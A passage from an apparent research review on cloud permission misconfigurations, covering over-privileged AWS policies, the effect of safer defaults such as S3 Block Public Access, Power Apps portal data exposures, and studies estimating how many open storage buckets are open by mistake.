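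AWS also offers ready-made "managed policies" for common tasks. Yeboah-Duako and Datta say these are better than wildcards but often grant more than an application needs, though they don't measure how much of the gap these policies caused. A managed policy can also change without the customer's involvement. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read S3 files to a policy meant to give its support staff only descriptive information. An auditor who found that permission in a customer's account could not have inferred that the customer intended to grant it.

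### How good the estimate is

The tool can err in both directions. It counted only 59.2 percent of the applications with a wildcard as over-privileged, which leaves about 75 that had a wildcard but supposedly no excess permissions. Most of the wildcards covered a whole service, and hardly any program uses every operation a service offers, so the figure of 47.7 percent is probably too low.

However, the tool can miss requests that pass through other companies' software and then count a needed permission as excess. This may have happened with a photo-management application in the study. Its policy included seven Rekognition permissions for each of 18 functions. The tool found no code that used them, and the researchers concluded that all 126 grants were unnecessary. But the application uses Rekognition to identify faces, has functions with names such as "faces" and "collectionCreate", and uses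 a framework that keeps the tool from detecting some requests. The researchers couldn't check whether the functions needed the permissions, because the application failed to deploy.

The researchers tested 31 functions from the other four applications in their case studies. With the reduced permissions, 29 behaved as before in a simulated version of AWS. Deployment problems kept nine from being tested on AWS itself, but 21 of the remaining 22 behaved as before there. They attribute only one failure to a permission that the tool had wrongly removed.

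Public code may also differ from what companies run. The researchers left out projects with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) to avoid experiments and unfinished work, but the sample still contains starter projects. Someone writing a demonstration that will never hold real data has little reason to write a strict access policy.

### What the authors of loose policies knew

Measures of over-privilege show how much unneeded access was granted, but not whether the person granting it knew it was unneeded. A developer who enters `s3:*`, which allows every S3 operation, may know the one operation that the program needs and prefer not to look up its exact name. Another may not know which operations the program performs, because a library makes the requests. The second developer has neither misjudged which rule takes precedence nor weighed a narrow permission against a broad one.

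One case study looks more like a misunderstanding than a shortcut. A restaurant-ordering application had 570 grants, and 517 of them came from `codedeploy:*`, a wildcard for the service that installs new versions of software. The developer apparently wanted to automate installation, but the deployment system does that, not the functions that take customers' orders. Someone who understood this would have no reason to give the functions these permissions, even to save time.

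Yeboah-Duako and Datta think that developers use wildcards to speed up deployment, which would make many of the grants deliberate. They emailed the owners of the five case-study applications on 2 June 2026, but none had replied by the time they wrote the paper, so their explanation is based only on the policies.

The smaller excess among permissions that expose passwords and keys is a better sign of deliberate choice. Removing unnecessary permissions would cut this group by 77.0 percent, compared with 99.65 percent for permissions of all kinds. The researchers suggest that developers take more care with secrets. If so, at least some developers adjust their grants to the risk, which requires knowing that a grant is too broad. But wildcards were most common for two storage services, S3 and DynamoDB, and that alone could explain why the excess was larger for other kinds of permission.

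Studies of administrators' online questions suggest that ignorance is a cause. Busch and colleagues read 316 Stack Exchange posts about securing computer systems and found that access control was among the hardest areas, and that people sometimes applied security measures without clearly understanding their effect. *Mapping the Cloud* (Hashmi, 2026) reports on 251,000 Stack Overflow posts and lists copied code, generic documentation and fundamental gaps in knowledge among the difficulties. An Internet Society article on cloud configuration posts puts authentication and access control first among the problems. However, all three sources over-represent confusion, because administrators who knowingly take a shortcut have no need to ask about it.

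Interviews could correct for this, but only if interviewers ask people why they granted too much access. Singh, Kuzminykh and Ghita (2024), in *Industry Perception of Security Challenges with Identity Access Management Solutions*, spoke to 45 security professionals, who named default settings, badly managed accounts for programs and poor reviews of existing access among the main weaknesses of cloud systems. Poor access reviews would explain why a wildcard stays in place for years. None of the questions listed in the paper was about why someone had granted too much in the first place.

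The clearest examples of people knowingly granting too much access come from outside the cloud. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Reclaiming the Keys to the Kingdom*, many universities routinely give users administrator rights, and ideals of free information and trust still influence their security policies. A commentator on a survey by the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that organisations give employees full rights partly because it "makes life easier" by letting them do their jobs "without the pushback". These are opinions about organisations in general, not admissions by people who had granted the rights. Still, someone who makes a colleague the administrator of a computer has a fair idea of what that allows, whereas a developer who enters `s3:*` may never have heard of most of the operations it covers.

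## The view that defaults settle the outcome

Many permissions get less thought than a developer gives to entering `s3:*`, because systems arrive with settings already in place and work well enough if nobody changes them. If most people keep the defaults, the error rate depends mainly on the vendor's choices, and training administrators would do little to change it. Two earlier cases fit this view. Check Point's safer defaults helped only people who started from scratch, and one rule in Oracle's Ubuntu image left the same gap on every machine started from it.

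### Settings that people leave alone

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, publishes figures from its customers' cloud accounts, and some of them show how rarely people change a default. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, creates a long-lived key with each new resource for using AI models. Anyone who steals the key can use it until the owner cancels it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97 percent of Azure organisations leave this default in place. On Amazon's Bedrock service, only 17 percent of customers use such keys. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the Azure figure counts available keys and the Bedrock figure counts keys in use.

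People also leave a loose setting alone when tightening it would disrupt nothing. Virtual machines on AWS get their temporary credentials from an internal service. Attackers can trick the older version of that service more easily, so AWS lets owners require the newer one. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), 70 percent of machines had used only the newer version in the previous two weeks, but just 32 percent had the old one switched off. The owners of at least 38 percent could therefore have switched it off without disrupting anything the machines had recently done. The old version was off on 42 percent of machines launched in the two weeks before the count and on 10 percent of those over a year old. AWS had by then made this the default for one popular system image, though growing awareness may explain some of the difference.

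Firewalls show a similar pattern. In the 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 13 percent of virtual machines on Google Cloud accepted connections from the internet on at least one port, compared with 7 percent on AWS and 3 percent on Azure. Google's default network has firewall rules that allow remote logins from anywhere, and Datadog suspects these rules explain the difference. That is plausible, but the three providers may also attract different customers, and Datadog doesn't compare Google projects with and without the default network.

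### Three layers of permission and a block above them

Amazon S3 offers a better test, because AWS changed its defaults in 2018 and again in 2023. An owner has three ways to give access to a bucket:

- A user policy, attached to a person or program in the owner's account, lists what that user may do.
- A bucket policy, attached to the bucket, can admit anyone from a single user to the whole world.
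- An S3 ACL, attached to a bucket or a single file, grants access to other accounts or to the predefined groups.

A stranger who hasn't signed in has no user policy, so only a bucket policy or an ACL can open a bucket to the public. S3 Block Public Access, which AWS (2018) announced on 15 November of that year, overrides both. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes four settings, two for each kind of grant:

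| | Rejects new public grants | Makes public grants ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| S3 ACLs | `BlockPublicAcls` | `IgnorePublicAcls` |
| Bucket policies | `BlockPublicPolicy` | `RestrictPublicBuckets` |

Suppose a company's S3 bucket has a policy that allows anyone (`*`) to perform `s3:GetObject` on every file. If a stranger requests the customer list and no deny applies, S3 sends the file.

An administrator notices and turns on `BlockPublicPolicy`. The stranger can still download the list, because this setting only stops people from saving new public policies. The administrator then turns on `RestrictPublicBuckets`, and S3 denies the stranger's next request, although the policy is unchanged. This second setting restricts a bucket with a public policy to its owner and AWS's own services, so a partner company that the policy explicitly allows also loses access.

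Administrators can apply the four settings to one bucket or to the whole account, including future buckets. Changing a single bucket's settings cannot undo an account-level setting. When `IgnorePublicAcls` is on, public ACL grants have no effect, even if the owner has forgotten them.

### What AWS changed in 2018 and 2023

S3 buckets "are (and always have been) private" by default, according to AWS. The two changes therefore did not affect who could read a new bucket, but they made buckets harder to open to the public.

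From November 2018, buckets that people created in the S3 console, AWS's web interface, started with all four settings on, but buckets created by scripts and other programs did not. On 13 December 2022, AWS announced that it would extend the default to every new bucket. It began the rollout on 5 April 2023 and had reached all its regions by 28 April (AWS, 2023).

The same change disabled ACLs on new buckets. To repeat the "Authenticated Users" mistake of 2017, an owner would now have to turn ACLs back on and remove the block before making the grant. Opening a bucket through its policy now takes two steps instead of one. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, S3 rejects a public policy with an "Access Denied" error until the owner deletes the block, which requires a particular permission.

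AWS (2022) told customers, "There is no change for existing buckets." A bucket that a script made public in 2016 could therefore remain public unless its owner made it private or turned on Block Public Access.

The fact that AWS buckets start out private is evidence against the view that defaults settle everything. Before the block existed, badly configured buckets had exposed files at Viacom, Verizon, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton, among others, as SecurityWeek recalled in 2018. Those buckets were exposed because someone had changed the default, either by granting access directly or by using a script or template that granted it.

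Telling owners about the problem was not enough either. In 2017 AWS labelled public buckets in the console and moved them to the top of the list. Researchers kept finding leaks, and TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concluded that "none of this seemed to work". That conclusion is a little too strong, since nobody knows how many buckets would have stayed open without the labels.

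### More protected buckets, about as many open ones

Datadog's figures run from just before the 2023 change to well after it:

| Data collected | Buckets fully covered by the block | Public buckets |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | 52% | 2% |
| September–October 2023 | 72% | 1.5% |
| September 2024 | 79% | 1.48% |

Coverage means that all four settings are on, for either the bucket or its account. The 2 percent figure comes from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), which drew on more than 600 organisations. It isn't comparable with the later figures, which cover thousands of organisations and use a different definition. In 2022 Datadog counted certain ACL grants as well as bucket policies, whether or not the block overrode them. From 2023 it counted a bucket as public only if its policy let anyone read all the files and the block did not prevent it.

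Datadog's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that adoption of public access blocks was "plateauing". The 2026 edition has no figures on public buckets.

Most owners keep the private default. Even among the 21 percent of buckets without full coverage in 2024, only about one in 14 was public by Datadog's definition. It is harder to tell whether the new default reduced the number of errors among owners who don't keep it.

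Datadog doesn't separate S3 buckets by age, but a rough calculation shows how much of the rise in coverage the default could explain. Suppose every new bucket keeps the block, nobody changes an old bucket, and owners delete covered and uncovered buckets at the same rate. To lift coverage from c₁ to c₂, new buckets would have to make up this share of the total:

(c₂ − c₁) / (1 − c₁)

For the default alone to explain the rise from 52 to 72 percent, new buckets would have to make up 42 percent of all buckets (0.20 / 0.48). That seems too many for a single year, especially as scripts could still create buckets without the block for about half of that year. Many owners probably turned the block on themselves, as Datadog also believes. For the rise from 72 to 79 percent, the share is 25 percent, so the default is a more plausible explanation.

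However, the share of buckets that were public hardly changed from 1.5 percent. If a quarter of the buckets in 2024 were new and all of them were closed, it should have fallen to about 1.1 percent. Some owners may have removed the block from new buckets and opened them, perhaps for good reasons, or opened older buckets that never had it.

The change in Datadog's sample could also have hidden a real fall in the share of open buckets. The 2023 data came from customers of its cloud security product, who Datadog warned were probably more careful than average. In 2024 it added customers of its monitoring and logging products. If these customers had more open buckets, the overall share could have stayed level while individual organisations improved.

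Datadog no longer counted buckets that were open only through an ACL, so its figures leave out the error that the 2023 change was best suited to prevent. If misreadings of "Authenticated Users" became rarer once new buckets had ACLs switched off, the drop would not appear in these figures. Datadog also excluded buckets set up as static websites, reasonably assuming that their owners meant them to be public.

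Azure's figures seem to give more support to the view that defaults settle the outcome. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts after November 2023, and the share of publicly accessible containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets, fell from 5 percent in 2023 to 2.6 percent in 2024. Datadog takes this as a sign that safe defaults are "extremely powerful". But new, closed containers would have to make up 48 percent of the total within about ten months to cause this drop on their own. Probably some owners also closed old containers, or the change of sample affected the result. The reported rise in coverage from 21 to 42 percent is also doubtful, because the 2023 edition describes its 21 percent as "two out of five", which would be 40 percent.

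### Power Apps lists that started open

The case that defaults settle the outcome is stronger when the default itself is unsafe. Microsoft's Power Apps portals let organisations build public websites with little programming. A portal stores its data in tables and shows selected records through "lists". Developers can also turn on a data feed that lets other programs fetch a list directly, using a standard called OData.

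By default, table permissions kept anonymous visitors out. But those permissions did not apply to a list unless the developer turned on a separate setting, "Enable Table Permissions", which was off by default. A developer could therefore write correct permissions for a table of patients, turn on the feed for a list of appointments, and publish every patient's details without choosing to make them public.

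A researcher at UpGuard found one such portal on 24 May 2021, and the company went on to find more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. Some lists held nothing sensitive, since a vaccination provider may well want to publish its locations and available appointments. But according to UpGuard's *By Design* (2021), the portals exposed 38 million records, and UpGuard notified 47 organisations that personal information was publicly accessible. The transport company J.B. Hunt had more than 250,000 records with what appeared to be US Social Security numbers. One of Microsoft's own portals exposed the contact details of 332,000 people on its payroll.

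UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design". The documentation warned that the feed would be public without the extra setting. A Microsoft spokesperson said only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Power Apps misconfiguration exposes data from 38 million records*.

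That reply is consistent with the default having a strong effect, because the setting mattered mainly to customers who turned on the feed. The useful figure would be the share of those customers who left permissions off. UpGuard could have measured this, since protected lists returned a refusal instead of data, but it reported only the open lists.

Both a default setting and a misunderstanding contributed to this case. Developers chose to use the feed but apparently did not mean to make it public, and several government bodies told UpGuard that their security reviews had missed the problem. Inexperience is a weak explanation, because Microsoft's own portals were also exposed.

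Microsoft later turned table permissions on by default. *The Microsoft Power Apps Portal Data Leak Revisited* describes a test of the change by Zenity, a company that sells security products for such platforms. The portal's editing screen would not save a list that had a feed but no permissions. Zenity's researchers then switched the permissions off through a programming interface, but the feed still did not return the data. Microsoft had applied the same protection to feeds on older portals, whereas AWS left existing buckets unchanged. Microsoft's approach closed the old gaps at once but could break programs that relied on open feeds.

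In September 2024 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found several million sensitive records open to the public on Power Pages, as the product is now called. One supplier to Britain's National Health Service had exposed information on more than 1.1 million employees. In *Microsoft Power Pages*, Costello (2024) traces nearly all the exposures he found to a table permission with "Global Access", which covers every row, granted to a role that outsiders could hold, in many cases "Anonymous Users". Microsoft's settings page shows a warning icon beside such a grant.

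The other role was "Authenticated Users", which covers anyone logged in to the site. New sites let visitors register by default, so a stranger can create an account and get whatever access the role has. Costello argues that organisations give this role more access because they think of it as internal. If so, they are making the same scope error as in S3, and open registration by default makes it dangerous.

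Costello's findings show that people opened up data under a closed default by explicitly granting access. Microsoft's *Configuring table permissions* now states that the platform restricts access to records automatically and that owners must configure permissions to allow it. Comparing the records Costello found with the 38 million UpGuard found doesn't show whether the new default reduced exposure, because Costello used a newer programming interface, did only authorised testing and did not report what share of sites exposed data.

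### Switching the protection off

A safe default can also push people towards a worse setting if it blocks something they need. Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged* notes that some S3 users turn off Block Public Access because they want a bucket to serve public content. The option to turn it off exists for this purpose, but the risk is that someone uses it to get past an error without working out whether the bucket needs to be public.

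In its 2022 report, Datadog suggested that teams write looser policies after "one too many 'access denied' errors", but it did not measure how often this happens. The experiments with uninformative error messages make the suggestion believable. An organisation whose script had created public buckets for years would have got this kind of error in April 2023. The quickest fix was to add a command that deletes the block. Once that command is in a shared script, every bucket the script later creates starts without that protection, and colleagues who run it inherit a setting that one person chose.

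According to the published figures, owners could have left the block off, wholly or partly, on at most 21 percent of buckets in September 2024, and many of those were probably old buckets that had never had it. If new buckets kept the block and gradually replaced old ones, coverage should have kept rising in 2025, but it leveled off. Owners often removing the block could explain the plateau, but so could owners creating few buckets and seldom deleting old ones.

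AWS's activity logs can record changes to the block on public access, so a researcher with access to enough accounts could settle much of this. For buckets created since April 2023, the researcher would count how many lost the block and how many of those were then granted public access, and check whether a person or a script made each change. Buckets that lost the block but never became public would be particularly informative, because their owners gave up the protection without using the access it prevented.

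## How much open cloud storage is open by mistake

If owners mostly misread permissions or inherit them, most storage buckets that anyone can open are leaks, but if owners mostly know what they are granting, many are websites, software downloads or shared data sets that work as intended. Researchers have found hundreds of thousands of open buckets. However, a scan from outside records only the settings and sometimes the file names, so researchers have to infer the owner's reasons.

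### One bucket in six

In 2013 the security company Rapid7 found 12,328 Amazon S3 buckets and could list the files in 1,951 of them, about one in six. Will Vandevanter, who did the research, describes it in Help Net Security's *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data*. S3 has no public directory of buckets, but a bucket's name is part of its web address. Anyone who guesses a name can enter the address and get a list of files, an "Access Denied" message or an error if no such bucket exists. Vandevanter tried variations on the names of large companies and popular websites, such as "walmart-backup", and searched Bing. He found most of the buckets through links to S3 in web server responses from an earlier scan.

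A bucket linked from a web page probably holds part of that page. About 60 percent of the listed files were images, most of them harmless. But Vandevanter's team also found database backups, employees' personal information and source code containing passwords in a sample of more than 40,000 files. He doesn't report how many of the 1,951 buckets held such files, so it could have been a small minority or nearly all of them.

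Others soon repeated the figure as if it counted leaks. Securosis, a security research firm, described it as one in six buckets containing sensitive information, although it was arguing that owners have to make a bucket public deliberately. The Securosis writer kept a public bucket for a training course, and Amazon had emailed a warning about it. A scan would have counted that bucket along with the leaks.

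### Testing reading and writing as well as listing

Continella and colleagues ran a much larger scan between February and June 2018. They found 240,461 buckets: 55 percent by guessing names, 44 percent from passive DNS databases, which store names that computers have looked up, and 1 percent from links on popular websites. They then ran three tests without logging in:

1. They asked S3 for a list of the bucket's files.
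2. If they got a list, they picked 30 files at random and requested only the headers, which reveal whether a file is readable without downloading it.
3. They tried to upload a text file that explained the security problem and how to fix it.

| What a stranger could do | Buckets | Share of all buckets found |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 34,145 | 14.20% |
| Read at least some of the sampled files | 27,492 | 11.43% |
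| Upload a file | 6,599 | 2.74% |

The paper's introduction gives lower shares for the same tests (11.01, 8.46 and 2.29 percent) and doesn't explain the difference. The shares in the table match the counts.

A scan that starts by listing a bucket's files misses public buckets that let anyone read files but not list them. This setting works for websites because each page gives the browser the addresses of the files it needs. The scan would count these buckets as private, so it leaves out some websites with carefully chosen settings and some confidential files that anyone with the address could open.

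### Why public uploads are stronger evidence of a mistake

An owner who runs a website from a bucket needs visitors to read the files but has no reason to let them replace any. Continella and colleagues found 175 websites that strangers could have defaced, because the sites loaded images or other material from buckets that anyone could write to. One belonged to a national newspaper in South America, which loaded two pictures on its home page from such a bucket. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* site served visitors a program that mined cryptocurrency on their computers, after its bucket had let strangers overwrite files.

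An owner may deliberately let strangers leave files in a bucket, and some open buckets are decoys. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues set up 112 buckets that anyone could read and write to, so that they could see how attackers behave. They gave the buckets names such as "teslaproduction" and filled them with files such as a client list of invented names and social security numbers. The first scanner arrived within 40 minutes. A researcher might have mistaken "teslaproduction" for a serious leak at a car maker. Drop boxes and decoys probably explain only a small part of the 6,599 writable buckets, but public websites could easily explain a large part of the readable ones.

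### How the names were found

Cable, Gregory and colleagues argued in *Stratosphere* (2021) that earlier scans had missed many of the worst cases because they guessed bucket names that were too simple. When they rebuilt the guessing program from the 2018 study, over 99 percent of the buckets it found had names of three or four characters, whereas 98 percent of the names in DNS records and search results were longer. Public buckets with sensitive files or loose permissions were also twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names.

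Their own system, Stratosphere, guesses bucket names using methods from password cracking. It learns which words, numbers and symbols are common in known bucket names and in what order they appear, then combines them into new names. After seeing many names that end in "-prod", for example, it can try other words in front of that ending. It checks which of the guessed buckets exist, adds their names to its examples and repeats the process.

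Cable and colleagues combined these guesses with names from other sources and reached 2.1 million buckets on Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. The percentages below come from their counts for some of the sources:

| Source of the names | Buckets found | Public | Public buckets with sensitive file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 77,985 | 6% | 1% |
| Rebuilt 2018 guesser | 125,712 | 13% | 1% |
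| Stratosphere's best guesser | 286,610 | 5% | 2% |
| DNS records from Farsight | 773,595 | 12% | 3% |
| DNS records from VirusTotal | 91,414 | 19% | 14% |
| Bing searches | 16,998 | 25% | 26% |

The share of public buckets ranges from 5 to 25 percent depending only on where the bucket names came from. Names from web traffic more often belong to buckets meant for public use, because every visit to a website may trigger a lookup of its bucket's name, while a private archive may get few lookups. Bing's results are skewed further towards public use, since a search engine mostly finds what people have published or linked to. The high share of Bing's buckets with sensitive file names may partly reflect their size, because a bucket with 100,000 files is more likely than one with ten to turn up in a search and to contain a suspicious name.

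The table supports only part of the criticism of short names. The share of public buckets was about the same for the rebuilt guesser as for Farsight's records, but the guesser's buckets were less than half as likely to contain sensitive file names. A sample of short names therefore understates the exposure of sensitive data more than it understates public access. The criticism also applies more to the rebuilt program than to the original study. Continella and colleagues reported that three- and four-character combinations made up only about 4 percent of the buckets they guessed, and they took nearly half their sample from DNS records. Cable and colleagues had to choose some of the rebuilt program's settings because the 2018 paper didn't give them.

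The overall rate in the 2021 study is also uncertain. The paper reports 173,000 listable buckets and calls this 13 percent, but 173,000 is about 8 percent of 2.1 million. A calculation from the paper's permission figures gives about 197,000 public buckets, or 9.5 percent.

All these rates are far above the 1.48 percent of buckets that Datadog, counting from inside its customers' accounts, found to be public in 2024. Datadog defined "public" more narrowly, but it could also count every bucket in an account, including those with names no scanner would guess. Many of those are presumably private, so outside scans probably overstate the share of all buckets that are public.

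### What counts as vulnerable

Cable and colleagues call a bucket vulnerable if it meets either of two conditions:

- Anyone can see that it holds sensitive content, judging by about 60 file-name patterns for things like private keys and database backups.
- Its ACL lets anyone upload files, delete files or change the ACL itself.

By the first test, 10.6 percent of public buckets held sensitive data. The researchers did not open the files, so a backup of made-up test data would count as sensitive. The paper's own counts by source also add up to only about 9,900 sensitive buckets, or less than 6 percent of 173,000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

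The second test was possible only when strangers could read the bucket's ACL, which was true of about a quarter of the public AWS buckets. Of these, 13.4 percent allowed anyone to upload or delete files. The rate for the other buckets is probably lower, because an owner who gives strangers every available permission also lets them read the ACL. But even if none of the others allowed this, the share among all public AWS buckets would be about 3 percent.

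Some private buckets also failed this test. Strangers could read the ACLs of 11,753 private AWS buckets, and 636 of those ACLs (5.4 percent) let anyone rewrite them. A stranger who tries to list the files in such a bucket gets an error, but unless another policy stops him, he can replace the ACL with one that admits him, copy the files and restore the old ACL. It is hard to think of a reason to want this setting, so these buckets are better evidence of error than almost any public bucket. A scan for open buckets would still count them as closed. Few private buckets have a readable ACL, so the 5.4 percent rate cannot be applied to private buckets in general. The 636 known cases are about 0.06 percent of the private AWS buckets in the study.

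Cable and colleagues also concluded that the problem was getting worse on AWS, because buckets created or updated in the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier. Some of that difference may be because owners of the older buckets had had a decade to fix or delete vulnerable ones. The data also predate AWS's decision to block public access to all new buckets by default.

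### Counts since 2022

Several later figures come from companies that sell security products, and each uses its own definition of sensitive data. In 2022 Laminar Labs found personal information in one in five public-facing buckets (Goldman, 2022, *One in Five Public-Facing Cloud Storage Buckets Expose Sensitive Data*). Tenable (2025) found sensitive data in 9 percent of publicly accessible cloud storage. Tenable ran its scans between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CIO Dive gives the shares by provider as 16.7 percent for AWS, 6.5 percent for Google and 3.2 percent for Azure. The two companies were looking for different things, so the lower figure from Tenable is not evidence of improvement.

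The largest counts come from indexes that list only open buckets. *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), an analysis for the company Mysterium VPN, covers a March 2026 index of 535,480 listable buckets on five cloud services, with 19.6 billion files. TechNadu reports that another index, Odin, had over 660,000 exposed buckets. Neither total can give an error rate, because the indexes leave out closed buckets and don't distinguish buckets that host websites from leaks. *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* (Paganini, 2026) nevertheless describes all the buckets in Zukas's count as misconfigured.

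The totals are also an unreliable measure of trends. An index called Grayhat Warfare listed 647,673 open buckets in July 2023 and 416,693 that September, a fall of 36 percent in 11 weeks. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) point out in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* that some owners close their buckets between scans and others ask the index to remove their links, while new open buckets keep appearing.

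### Working keys in open buckets

El Yadmani and colleagues looked for passwords and keys that still worked, which hardly anyone would publish on purpose. They started with the 453,296 open buckets that Grayhat Warfare listed in January 2024 and downloaded about nine million files of ten types that programmers often use for settings and scripts. After removing duplicates, they searched for text in the format of known keys, then tested each candidate in a way that would do no harm. For example, they tested a Dropbox key by sending a request and checking only whether Dropbox accepted or refused it.

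The researchers found 215 working secrets in 192 files. One set of AWS credentials, in a bucket belonging to a government body, gave access to 230 other buckets. If each of the 192 files was in a different bucket, about one open bucket in 2,400 contained a working secret. The true number of working secrets is higher, because the researchers searched only some file types and tested only secrets they could check safely.

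These results also suggest caution about counts based on file names. Zukas reports 685,047 "credential and key files", including `.env` files, where programs often store passwords. El Yadmani and colleagues found 4,106 different `.env` files but could confirm a working secret in only 18. Some of the rest may have held expired keys or passwords they couldn't test, but many files with alarming names are probably harmless. Zukas's total also includes certificates, which websites send to every visitor.

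With help from a volunteer security organisation, El Yadmani and colleagues reported 160 of the leaks to the owners. Within five months the owners had taken some action on 95 of them, or 59 percent, including 26 in less than a day. The actions varied:

| What the owner did | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the key but left the file and bucket open | 33 |
| Blocked the file and cancelled the key | 18 |
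| Blocked the file only | 19 |
| Closed the bucket, blocked the file and cancelled the key | 19 |
| Closed the bucket and blocked the file, but left the key working | 6 |

El Yadmani and colleagues conclude that the leaks were largely unintentional. That is a fair conclusion about the keys, but the bucket stayed open in 70 of the 95 cases. Many of those buckets may have been public on purpose but contained the wrong file, as may have happened at Alteryx. In such cases the access rule does what its owner wanted, so the explanations for bad rules don't apply. Other owners may have wanted a quick fix and feared closing a bucket that a website depended on.

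An owner's failure to act is even harder to interpret. Cable and colleagues reported ten sensitive buckets, and five were still public at the end of their study. One of the five held customer invoices from an identity protection company, which is very unlikely to have meant to publish them. A property management company replied that it knew about the problem, but left its bucket open. The researchers also found 4,769 public buckets in which earlier scanners had left a file warning the owner that anyone could upload. Owners had kept adding files to 46 percent of these buckets, which Cable and colleagues took to mean that the owners hadn't noticed the warning. But a script may have been uploading the files without anyone looking at the bucket.

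A repair may not last. The owner of the file containing the government credentials blocked access to it a day after the first report, but six days later it was public again. El Yadmani and colleagues suspect that an automated system had republished it with the wrong permissions.

### Lower and upper bounds

These figures allow a rough calculation of how many public buckets expose something by mistake. Let s be the share of public buckets that hold sensitive data and f the share of owners who act after a warning. Out of 1,000 public buckets, the number of mistakes is then

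at least 1,000 × s × f, and at most 1,000

The 2021 study gives 10.6 percent for s, or 5.7 percent if its counts by source are right. The study of working keys gives two values for f: 95 out of 160 for any action, and 25 out of 160 for closing the bucket.

| Which public buckets count as mistakes | If s is 5.7% | If s is 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, and the owner would close the bucket | 9 | 17 |
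| Sensitive, and the owner would act in some way | 34 | 63 |
| All sensitive ones | 57 | 106 |
| All public ones | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second row is the lower bound for data exposed by mistake, and the first is a lower bound for buckets that shouldn't have been public at all. Both rest on three assumptions:

- Owners who act after a warning had made a mistake, and owners who don't act had meant to share the data. The second half is certainly wrong in some cases, which makes the lower bounds too low.
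- Every public bucket without sensitive file names is intentional. This also makes the lower bounds too low, while the upper bound assumes the opposite.
- Owners of sensitive buckets in general would respond like the owners of the leaked keys. This is the weakest assumption. A working key in a public file is plainly an error, but a database backup might be there for people to download, so fewer owners might act. In that case the lower bounds are too high.

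Somewhere between 3 and 100 percent of public buckets expose something by mistake. The range is so wide because roughly nine in ten public buckets contain nothing obviously sensitive, and none of these studies asked bucket owners whether they meant to allow public access. If 9.5 percent of all buckets are public, as the 2021 permission figures imply, then between 3 and 95 of every 1,000 buckets expose something by mistake.

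The upload test gives a higher lower bound. In the 2018 scan, 27 of every 1,000 buckets accepted an uploaded file from a stranger. Even if a tenth of those were drop boxes or decoys, about 25 in 1,000 had a permission their owners presumably didn't want. This estimate doesn't depend on file names or on whether owners reply to email. In the same sample, 142 in 1,000 buckets were listable, so the range for buckets open by mistake narrows to between 25 and roughly 142 in 1,000.

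Those numbers describe S3 buckets that researchers could find in 2018, and they may be much too high for buckets today. In Datadog's 2024 count, only about 15 buckets in 1,000 were public, fewer than the 2018 lower bound for buckets open by mistake alone. Datadog's narrower definition and different sample could account for part of the difference, so it is unclear how much of it is a real improvement. A new upload test on a current sample would help settle that.

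## What owners and investigators say went wrong

None of the researchers who scanned for open buckets asked the owners what they had meant to allow. For *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration*, their 2002 study of internet routing, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson did ask the people responsible what they had intended. Routing rules determine which paths traffic takes, not who may reach what, so the study's percentages don't apply to firewalls or cloud policies, but its method could.

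### Emails about 4,432 suspicious changes

Deliberate changes to a route usually last, so the researchers looked for changes that disappeared within a day. They searched for two kinds of error. In an origin misconfiguration, a network announces addresses it shouldn't, such as somebody else's. In an export misconfiguration, it passes on a route it shouldn't have shared.

The researchers emailed the operators behind each change, giving the addresses involved, the start time and the duration, and asked what had happened. About 30 percent of the emails bounced, and many others reached people who had left or had nothing to do with the network. The researchers still got useful answers about 1,102 of 3,748 suspected origin incidents (29 percent) and 245 of 684 suspected export incidents (36 percent).

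In both groups, 86 percent of the incidents for which the researchers received email replies were errors. The rest, which the researchers would otherwise have counted as errors, had other explanations, such as tests, moves to a new provider and backup routes that came into use when a link failed.

They then divided the errors into slips and mistakes (errors in the plan itself). Their counts give these shares:

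| Confirmed errors | Mistakes | Slips | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (945 incidents) | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Export (211 incidents) | 30% | 41% | 28% |
| Both (1,156 incidents) | 50% | 29% | 22% |

Mahajan and colleagues had expected slips to dominate, and they do when the origin incidents are measured by the number of address blocks wrongly announced. Slips accounted for 51 percent of those blocks and mistakes for 37 percent. A single slip in a command that copies routes from one system to another can cause a network to announce hundreds of blocks at once.

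The division between slips and mistakes is also debatable in places. When in doubt, the researchers called an error a slip. In 104 of the 332 slips, the operator admitted to an error while changing the configuration but gave no details, so some of these may have been misunderstandings. The 574 mistakes include 52 incidents that the researchers traced to a router bug, to the way routers processed operators' maintenance scripts, or to both. Another 45 happened because an old configuration came back into use, in some cases because an operator had forgotten to save the new one, although the researchers give forgetting a command as an example of a slip.

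The largest single cause, with 431 incidents, was reliance on a provider's filters. Operators announced routes, wrongly believing that their provider's filters would stop them from spreading, and were surprised to hear that other networks could see the routes.

Another 46 incidents look like scope errors. Suppose a network has two providers and one customer, and its operator, with the direct link to the customer in mind, writes a rule that allows the network to announce the customer's addresses to both providers. If that link fails, the network receives another path to the customer through the first provider, and the same rule lets it announce that path to the second. The network then carries traffic between its two providers, usually unintentionally.

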